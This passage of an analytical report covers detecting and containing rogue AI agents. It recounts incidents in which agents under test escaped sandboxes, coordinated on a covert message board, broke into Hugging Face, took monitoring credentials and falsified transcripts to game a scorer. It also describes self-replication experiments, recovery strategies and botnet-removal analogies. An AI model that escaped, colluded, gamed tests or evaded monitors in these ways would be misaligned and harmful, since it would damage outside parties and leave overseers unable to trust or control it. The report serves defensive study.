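The company could arrange some independent sources itself. For instance, an electricity supplier's meter doesn't pass its readings through the AI company's computers, though its readings wouldn't show whether a job was rogue or approved. A copy of the agents' written reasoning that agents could neither read nor alter may be a better source. In METR's exercise at Anthropic, records of this reasoning would have exposed the attempt very quickly, so a protected copy might be more useful than several additional monitors. It would be much less useful if models learned to plan without writing anything down.

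Outsiders are a less dependable source than they seem. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the Hugging Face attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation that followed, limiting it to a short period and a few days on site. If agents had misled OpenAI, even a good-faith disclosure would have misled the public.

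Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside experts work inside their companies. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could look for themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the company they assess. Evaluators would also need their own tools. If they searched the records with the company's monitoring and its latest model, a fault in those systems could keep them from detecting it.

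### Rebuilding from trusted copies

A company that discovers the capture can try to undo it by wiping its machines, reinstalling its software from copies made before the capture began, and restoring older model weights. Security teams recover from human intruders in much the same way. The company owns all the machines, so it doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

The company has to know when the tampering began, however. If agents started in March and the company thinks they started in June, restoring a backup from May will bring the agents back. The company could normally get the date from its logs, but the agents may have altered them. Models trained after the capture make recovery harder still, because they could carry the agents' influence in their weights even if they have never run outside the approved systems. Shlegeris mentions poisoned training data as one of the few ways an AI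 might do enormous harm with a small number of actions.

The safe choice is to go back further than seems necessary, but doing so loses more progress as models improve faster. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. At that rate, discarding six months of models loses as much progress as discarding more than eleven months would have before. A company whose competitors had lost nothing would be tempted to pick a later starting point, or to clean the current model and hope that it worked. It would also have to rebuild with fewer AI assistants, since it couldn't trust the newest ones to check the code.

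Recovery remains possible while the company keeps old weights, and software that can run them, on storage its agents can't reach. Those weights stay the same however capable the agents become. But the company has to make the copies before it has any reason to think it will need them, and keep enough people who can rebuild its systems without the agents' help.

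## What the incidents of 2026 show about chances to detect

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. This is the best-documented case so far of AI agents taking several of the steps that a takeover attempt would need. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline, and METR and Redwood Research published their independent investigation of the agents' behavior.

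The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

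### From the first note to the last alarm

The agents weren't supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they could reach Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran to let them install approved software. They used it as a shared message board and eventually as a route to the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Sign it left | Who noticed, and how soon | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
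| April 20 to May 26 | Left files and then messages on Artifactory, and reached the internet | Stray files and requests to outside sites | An OpenAI team, two weeks after the first message and at about the time of the first internet access | Blocked that access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A scan of OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI's monitoring tool, the next day | Traced the scan to the test and let the test continue |
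| June 29 to July 5 | Kept control of Artifactory and overloaded it | An outage late on July 4 | OpenAI's responders, nine days after the agents became administrators | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 8–10 | Reached the internet again, set up a new board and found other people's passwords | New messages and unusual connections | Nobody at the time | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and data | Thousands of entries in Hugging Face's logs | Hugging Face, by the third day | Locked the agents out |
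| July 13 | Stole a key that made them administrators of the rebuilt Artifactory | Use of forged credentials | OpenAI, about six days later | Nothing until then |
| July 19 | Took over machines underneath Artifactory | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI's monitoring tool, at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

### Three alarms that came early enough

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on the afternoon of July 11. People at OpenAI had noticed the agents' misconduct 46, 14 and 6 days earlier. OpenAI later showed that it could begin stopping the tests within six hours of an alarm, so all three detections left enough time to act, but none prevented the attack.

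In May, staff saw an agent using the message board and accessing the internet without permission. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI disallowed this access but that agents kept finding other routes through May and June. On June 27, on-call staff correctly concluded that agents in the ExploitGym test were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

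The response on July 5 was much more thorough. Responders found that agents had given themselves a lasting administrator account, so they took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge didn't realize that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. The responders had fixed a software flaw, but agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service went online.

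The rebuild erased the old messages but didn't change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board was in use, and its later review of one training run found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication rose sharply during training. So the new agents were already inclined to look for a board, and when they couldn't use the old method, they found another. As in the earlier calculation about repeated attempts, further attempts can follow if the only response to detecting one is a repair.

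Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. There may have been more signals. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions and that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests (carried by Republic World as *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*). Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

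OpenAI noticed three of the four stages before the attack on Hugging Face. That 75% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of detection, because all three observations come from one incident at one company. The responses weren't independent either. Each time, the people responding underestimated the agents because they interpreted what they saw as a technical problem with a test.

OpenAI also calculates that the monitors it has since deployed, which read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, since the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its search for this kind of behavior after studying the incident, and detectors usually do well on the cases used to improve them.

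### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from July 7 onward. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

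Most of them were trying to find out how OpenAI would score the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts (the records of what each agent reasoned and did) and reject answers obtained by cheating. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

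Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses, but such objections rarely changed what the group did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. This weakens the hope that in a large group of AI agents, at least one will report the others.

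noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the total at roughly 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 came on July 11 alone. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). An attacker that fails thousands of times gives a defender thousands of chances to notice, though each failure may look like ordinary background noise.

### How Hugging Face noticed and how the attack ended

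Hugging Face detected the break-in when the language model system it was already using to sort security alerts connected several signals. It then had AI agents examine a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models for this work, but their safeguards blocked it because the requests contained real attack code, so it switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own machines.

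The agents went from running commands on a single machine to administrator access in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Most of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked the agents out, and OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending it. At around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and all eleven of the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had given no sign of expecting it. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13, and noze gives 14:14 UTC as the time of the last action.

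Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests they were taking. But the agents also obtained passwords for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging, so the damage was limited more by what they were looking for than by what they could reach.

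OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It discovered that the agents were involved on July 20, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them, and it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

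The Hugging Face incident supports counting detections by outsiders as chances to detect a takeover. Hugging Face noticed the agents about six days before OpenAI's next alarm, and its logs didn't depend on anything the agents could alter at OpenAI. But Hugging Face could only block the agents from its own systems. It didn't know which model was behind them, so it couldn't ask the developer to shut that model down.

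### Five and a half hours on July 19

The agents got furthest into OpenAI's systems after an alert had gone off. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring tool flagged some unusual requests. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for that tool. By 15:59, they had full control of a machine that Artifactory ran on. At 17:11, they deleted some of what they had created, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the tests.

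OpenAI reports that the agents obtained the monitoring credentials, but it does not report that they used them to switch anything off. If obtaining the credentials had been enough to stop the company from seeing what the agents were doing, responders would have had 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alarm. The response took 5 hours and 34 minutes, so they would have had to be more than twice as fast, even though the detector worked.

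In a separate run on the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to become administrators again. This was a small example of the lasting foothold for later models that Redwood Research warned about the following month. No agent had to keep running for six days, because the key and code were enough to regain access. Stopping every agent from the first group wouldn't have removed the key and code.

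The cleanup took nine days, longer than the shutdown, even though OpenAI owned all the machines and knew what it was looking for. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models and had locked away the weights. On July 29, it found another version from the same family, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

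### What falsified records do to the evidence

Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, or about 7%. These transcripts misrepresented what the agent had done or showed results that never occurred. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, and the reason agents gave was always to fool the automated scorer.

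A transcript is normally the best evidence of what an agent did. If the agent can change it, investigators need to compare it with records the agent can't reach, such as the logs of the company it attacked. The agents' reasoning also helped, because they openly described the falsification as they worked on it. An agent that falsified its transcript without mentioning it in its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

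The 7% is a minimum, because METR's automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, and more skillful falsification would be harder to find. METR argues that if agents had managed to erase evidence thoroughly, there would probably also be some moderately skillful attempts, and it saw none. This is a good argument about agents that were learning by trial and error in the open, but it would be weaker for an agent that already knew how to erase evidence.

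OpenAI reports, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both could be right if the logs accurately recorded the results returned to the agent, but those results were false. A monitor reading such a log would still be misled.

The investigation had other limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, and the period OpenAI let them study, June 26 to July 13, excluded the events of July 19. Almost everything they read came from the last week of that period. Their copy of the message board dates from July 20, after agents had gained control of the machines the board ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the copy's contents, but can't rule it out. The investigators also used an AI to read most of the material, and they didn't catch some of its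 mistakes for some time.

These limits affect some conclusions more than others. The dates of the alarms come from OpenAI's security systems and staff, and Hugging Face's records confirm the main events of the attack. The agents' intentions are less certain, because the evidence is mostly their own writing, summarized by a model that had also taken part.

### Which steps the agents reached

| Step | Did the agents reach it? |
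|---|---|
| Breaking out of the test environment | Yes, in May and again in July |
| Breaking into other systems | Yes, at Hugging Face and in a customer's workspace on Modal, a cloud company |
| Copying the weights out | There is no evidence that they did |
| Running a copy on independent compute | No known case; they ran commands on other people's machines, but the models stayed at OpenAI |
| Spreading by copying themselves | No; OpenAI had started all the agents |
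| Capturing the developer's own systems | In part, and for a short time |
| Gaining hard power | No |

OpenAI gives a detailed list of the code, data and passwords that the agents took from Hugging Face. Its list of events includes no transfer of OpenAI's weights, but also no explicit statement that no weights left. The most likely explanation is that the agents never tried to take them, since a copy of the model would not have helped them pass the test. Agents normally have no access to the machines that store the weights, but the 956 secrets these agents read on July 19 make that a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility of a transfer.

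The group grew only by recruiting agents that OpenAI had already started, not by replicating. When those agents' runs ended, the group shrank and had no way to replace them.

The partial capture of OpenAI's systems is the most serious incident in the table. Agents controlled Artifactory for more than a week in June and July and regained control on July 13. On July 19, they briefly had administrator rights over one of the company's cloud clusters. OpenAI could still stop the tests, rebuild the cluster and shut down the models. This route nevertheless alarms Cotra more than any other.

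So the agents did not pass a point of no return under any of the views described above. The three early alarms came well in time, and the late one on July 19 came in time for everything except preventing the theft of the monitoring credentials.

### Claude models and a miner at Alibaba

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta made similar admissions about their own systems after OpenAI's disclosure. In July, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models that it later traced to a misconfigured test environment.

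OpenAI's agents had to get past several barriers before they reached anyone else's computers, and they set off alarms on the way. The Claude models could connect directly to an outside target, so there was no breakout to detect, and the connection itself looked normal. One of them went undetected for roughly three months. A count of known incidents on July 16, when Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, would have left out all three of Anthropic's.

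The other case comes from researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Their December 2025 paper, *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues), describes an incident during the training of an agent called ROME. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

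The researchers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across training runs with no obvious pattern. When they compared the alert times with the training records, they found that the traffic coincided with moments when the agent was using tools and running code. Although none of its tasks called for it, the agent had diverted some of the chips to mining and, in one case, had opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone past the firewall.

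The researchers noticed the mining because of a general-purpose security product, while the measurements they used to follow the agent's training showed nothing wrong. Mining is also fairly easy to detect, because it uses a lot of computing power and its network traffic is recognizable. An agent that used the same chips to run a copy of itself might have looked much more like ordinary training. As with OpenAI's first alarms, people saw the sign early but at first explained it as something else.

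### Agents that weren't trying to hide

An optimist can point out that many warning signs came before anything irreversible. OpenAI's agents crashed a server, left tens of thousands of readable messages on the company's own machines and failed at most of what they tried. Three alarms went off before the agents harmed anyone outside the company. If the company had treated any one of those alarms as a reason to stop, it would have prevented the attack. On this reading, takeover attempts involve so much activity that defenders will get many chances to detect them, and defenders mainly need to take those chances seriously.

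A pessimist would reply that these agents had no long-term plan to protect. METR found that they often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. They dealt with whatever blocked their next move. An agent that intended to take over would have had a reason not to overload Artifactory, not to post its discoveries where anyone could read them, and perhaps not to attack Hugging Face.

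Careful agents could be much harder to detect than careless ones. Suppose again that an attempt has six steps, all early enough for a detection to be timely. If the defender has a 50% chance of noticing careless agents at each step, it has a 98% chance of noticing them at least once. If careful agents reduce the chance at each step to 10%, the overall chance falls to 47%. These figures are invented, but they show why a good record against careless agents can be a poor guide to performance against careful ones.

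Pessimists tend to overlook that agents who took more care to avoid detection would probably also be less capable. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have achieved alone. They could do this because anyone could find the board and join it. A secret group would have to recruit more slowly and share less, though how much capability it would lose is uncertain. The agents encrypted at least one stolen archive before moving it, and could presumably have encrypted their messages too.

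There are also hints that agents can think about concealment when it serves their purpose. One disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test. Another considered not posting a method on the board, apparently because if many other agents rushed to use it, someone might fix the flaw. Both required some idea of what people would notice, though neither amounts to a plan to deceive OpenAI.

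The pessimist has the better case about the agents' conduct, because nobody can apply the detection rate from this incident to a model that is trying to stay hidden. But the incident is good evidence about the defenders, whose response to an alarm depended much less on the agents' motives. The defenders needed hours to stop a test and days to find every version of a model, and they repeatedly mistook misconduct for a technical fault. A careful agent would leave weaker and more ambiguous signs, so defenders would probably respond to it more slowly than they did here.

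### Counting only the incidents that somebody found

All of this evidence comes from incidents that people detected, so it can understate how often AI systems hide what they do. Suppose that careless agents cause ten incidents, of which people discover nine, and that agents that hide their actions also cause ten, of which people discover one. Only one in ten known incidents then involves an agent that hid its actions, although half of all the incidents did.

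The known delays make the average time to detection look shorter than it is, because they cover only discovered incidents. Anthropic's incident counts because someone found it after roughly three months, but an incident that began in 2026 and takes two years to discover can't appear in any figure from that year. The average number of signs per incident will likewise look higher than it is, since incidents with more signs are more likely to be found.

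More searching seems to help, judging by the admissions that followed OpenAI's, but it doesn't show how many incidents remain undetected. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. AI companies could estimate their incidents the same way. Suppose one team finds ten incidents by reading transcripts, another finds eight by looking only at network records, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's incidents. If it also found 40% of all incidents, there were about twenty, and the two teams together missed about six.

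The method works only if the two searches are independent. An incident that is hard to see in both the transcripts and the network records will probably escape both teams, which would make the estimate too low. An agent that set out to hide would try to cause that kind of incident.

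## Whether copies on many machines can be found and removed

No known incident of 2026 involved an AI system copying its own weights onto new machines, so the evidence on self-copying comes from experiments. In 2026, two teams showed how far models can get against weakly defended targets. Researchers have studied removal much less, and the nearest evidence comes from long-running efforts against ordinary malware.

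### RepliBench and the separate skills

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. RepliBench, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining money and compute, getting the model's weights out, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

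The institute measured the chance that a model would succeed at a task at least once in ten attempts. The best of seven models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The measure is lenient because a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

The models could rent suitable servers through cloud providers' websites and handle cryptocurrency. They persuaded some simulated people to send them money, but failed completely at bank-style identity checks. The AI Security Institute found that they also struggled to set up copies on new machines and to keep access to them. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

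According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of models' ability to replicate themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although no model in its tests tried to replicate without prompting. But RepliBench scored the parts of replication separately, and a model that can do each part may still fail to put them together.

### Palisade's break-in and copying test

In more than 1,000 runs, Palisade Research tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a complete model and its harness there, and start the model (Air et al., May 2026). A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The prompt told the agent to take these steps, so the results show what models can do, not whether they would choose to do it.

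The targets were easy. Each ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one simple, common flaw. The application also exposed login details for the server, which real applications rarely do. The servers had none of the usual defenses, such as intrusion detection, and had chips powerful enough to run the model.

Qwen models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of the largest Qwen model tested. The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused.

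| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |
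| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |

Some models refused often. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so it produced a working copy in only 15% of its runs. But refusals are weak protection against open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train them not to refuse, and describing the task differently sometimes prevented a refusal.

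Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and almost all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs and transferred the weights in all 35. Claude got better at moving a large model and getting it working on an unfamiliar machine, but the planted flaws were too easy to exploit for the runs to show much progress in hacking.

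To spread, a copy must also be able to copy itself. In the longest test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy attacked one in Finland, and the next attacked one in India. The researchers had planted a different flaw in each target. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers ended the experiment.

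The largest Qwen model did less well in repeated tests, producing a working first copy in 19% of runs. When started from a working copy, the second stage succeeded in 9% of runs and the third in 6%. With one attempt at each stage, the whole chain would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

An escaped system could try to copy itself more than once, though. The number of copies grows if the average copy makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, making one new copy takes about 17 attempts on average. If each attempt takes an hour, defenders have to remove the average copy within about 17 hours to prevent growth. At a success rate of 33%, they have about three hours.

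These estimates assume there is always another suitable target. The prompt gave Palisade's agents an address, so they didn't have to look for a target. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

### Fifteen television boxes

A model that didn't need a data center would have far more machines to choose from. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes.

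In one experiment, researchers connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run Gemma4-26B-A4B, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

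In another experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, including Macs and small developer boards. Ordinary malware usually works only on the systems its author wrote it for.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested spreading by placing an agent in a network of eight simulated Android devices that accepted connections without a password. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that an agent using GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

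However, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each simulated device instead of copying itself. With 744 billion parameters, it was far too large for the devices and ran on a separate server. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without its help. The models that could manage the process were all too large for the hardware. The researchers did not test ordinary security controls, and The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that they did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centers.

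Zhou and Freeman expected models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, if they kept improving at their historical rate. They based the forecast on an index of general ability, not on a measured trend in replication. Even if the forecast proves right, a model running at the speed of the TV boxes would still need roughly one to six days to set itself up on a new host.

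The Kimwolf botnet (a network of hijacked devices) infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Anthropic estimated that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, but that their combined output would equal that of only about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, the number in five ordinary AI servers.

Tom's Hardware adds that setting up two million devices would take about 6,300 years of one agent's work. Because the copies would work at the same time, the elapsed time could be much shorter. If their number doubled every three days, one copy would become about 131,000 after 17 doublings, or 51 days, provided that nobody removed any and vulnerable devices did not run out.

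A population of copies might be very hard to remove yet have less computing power than a small company. But it could get better at spreading. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that in one test, copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts raised their success rate from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies all had identical weights, so the population could learn through its notes without any retraining.

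### Large transfers and easy networks

In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who doubts that an AI could move its weights unnoticed, also objects that many of the test networks are like "soft jelly". He expects much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, calls Palisade's result "more a worm with a planner attached".

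Palisade's success rates apply to servers with planted flaws and no defenses, and nobody can use them to calculate the chance of success against a real company. But a worm's planner makes more difference to removal than to the first break-in, because it lets the worm change its behavior when defenders respond.

The objection that transfers would be conspicuous gets weaker as capable models get smaller. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's test took up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At the same size per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 27 gigabytes, or about 13.5 with stronger compression. At 100 megabytes a second, 119 gigabytes takes about 20 minutes to transfer and 13.5 gigabytes takes just over two. The smaller model, which was also newer, copied itself successfully more often than the larger one.

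An agent may not need to copy the weights from its own machine. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent noticed that the Qwen model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face. A download from a well-known site looks much more ordinary than a large transfer between two unrelated servers. This works only for published models, so an escaped model whose weights were unpublished would still have to move them at least once.

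On household devices, network traffic might reveal the copies even if the transfer did not. A model running across 15 boxes has to send data between them for every token. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a trade-off between speed and stealth that helps defenders, since a model that spreads faster produces more unusual traffic. But few people inspect the traffic of their television box, and streaming video already uses several gigabytes in an evening, so the internet provider is probably the only party likely to notice.

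TechRadar also describes a replicator that carries no model weights and runs on stolen accounts with commercial AI services. Defenders would have no large file to detect, but the AI company could still shut it off.

### Suppressing a network without eliminating it

Two famous operations against botnets show how different these goals are.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Early versions generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses first. When a later version began generating 50,000 addresses a day, the coalition asked domain registries around the world to help block them. The operators lost most of their ability to command the infected machines, but the worm remained on millions of them for years.

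Emotet was a program that spread through malicious email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over its servers and used them to send the infected computers an update that removed the program in April. By November, Emotet had returned with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

The coalition suppressed Conficker without eliminating it. The police removed Emotet from most of the machines, but somebody who could rebuild it was still free. Both operations were still worthwhile because they disabled large criminal networks for months or longer.

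Conficker and Emotet also relied on a central channel through which their operators sent commands. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator might not have one. A Conficker machine that received no instructions could do little except spread, but a copy of an AI that loses contact with the others can still work out what to do next. Defenders can't count on it to obey an order to uninstall itself. Any surviving copy could also rebuild the network, as Emotet's operators did.

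Copies of an AI may also look different from one another. Air and colleagues found that their agents transferred the weights by several methods and gave each copy different file locations and startup scripts. Antivirus programs would be less useful against such varied copies, because they often look for features that every infected machine shares. This variety was not an attempt to hide, and an agent that wanted to hide could vary its copies more.

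Copies of a model are in some ways easier to counter than ordinary malware. A model's weights are thousands of times larger, and running them takes a lot of memory and processing power. Defenders can also learn more from a captured copy than from captured malware, because they can run it on their own machines in different situations and see where it tends to hide. The copy might behave differently if it detects signs of a test, but defenders can still test it thousands of times.

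### How fast removal has to be

The best removal figures come from Mirai, a botnet that has infected household devices since 2016. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that when an internet provider quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Among customers who received no notification, 74% of the infections were gone. One reason is that Mirai sits in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. An AI that saved its weights to permanent storage could survive a restart, so fewer copies would disappear by themselves.

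Suppose defenders could remove copies of an AI at a steady rate, as fast as Mirai infections disappeared, and that without removals the number of copies would double every five days.

| | Gone in 14 days | Time for half to go | Effect on the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notification | 74% | 7.2 days | Keeps growing, and doubles about every 16 days |
| Quarantine | 92% | 3.8 days | Shrinks, and halves about every 17 days |

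The number of copies shrinks only if removal halves it faster than replication doubles it. Quarantine would therefore work only against a replicator that takes more than about four days to double. Even with a doubling time of five days, reducing a million infected devices to one would take about eleven months.

Providers would also have to act together. If providers that used quarantine served only half of the devices, the number of copies would still double about every eight weeks, because copies on the other half could keep replacing those that were lost. This is a problem for any response that depends on voluntary cooperation across borders.

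Cleaning a device doesn't prevent another copy from infecting it. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, told Scripps News that many household devices never receive fixes for their security flaws. The owner of a vulnerable home router, for example, has to buy a new one. A lasting cleanup might therefore require people to replace millions of devices that still appear to work. In its study, Anthropic recommends making devices harder to infect but also preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay" (quoted in Cybernews, *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*).

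### Measures for a worldwide infection

In November 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US research organization, examined three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI to fight it. All three have serious drawbacks.

A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. Defenders would need many explosions to reach copies on several continents. The pulses would also disable hospitals, water systems and the defenders' own computers, while shielded data centers might keep running and weights stored on an unplugged drive could survive. The attack would therefore be far more certain to harm people than to harm the AI.

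A global shutdown of the internet would do less physical damage, but no single party could carry it out. The owners of tens of thousands of separately run networks would have to disconnect them under orders from many different governments. If they did, copies could no longer spread between sites, and a model split across devices in different homes would stop working, but a copy inside a single data center would keep running. Defenders would then have to clean the machines without the internet to coordinate the work or distribute software.

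Specialized AI could be much more selective, searching for copies, removing them and repairing the flaws they had used. But most infected machines would belong to other people, so it would have to break in or get permission from millions of owners. In 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia that removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch, but it produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks. A defensive AI that copied itself from machine to machine would also create a second population of copies that its makers might struggle to control.

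Specialized AI is still the most promising of the three, at least while defenders have better models and far more chips than the escaped system. It could work without copying itself if internet providers and cloud companies ran it on their own networks. That would avoid the worst problem with Welchia, but defenders would have to arrange this before an escape.

### Signs that people outside the company could find

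Anyone who wants to remove copies first has to find them, usually without help from the developer's monitors. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026) examines which signs outsiders could use. It draws on interviews with 14 experts from fields including AI security and intelligence work, and rates 12 kinds of evidence. Six of these seem most relevant to an escaped system. The last column covers the case where the system runs entirely on its own weights and hardware.

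| Sign | How feasible it is to collect | Value | If the system hosts itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High | Disappears |
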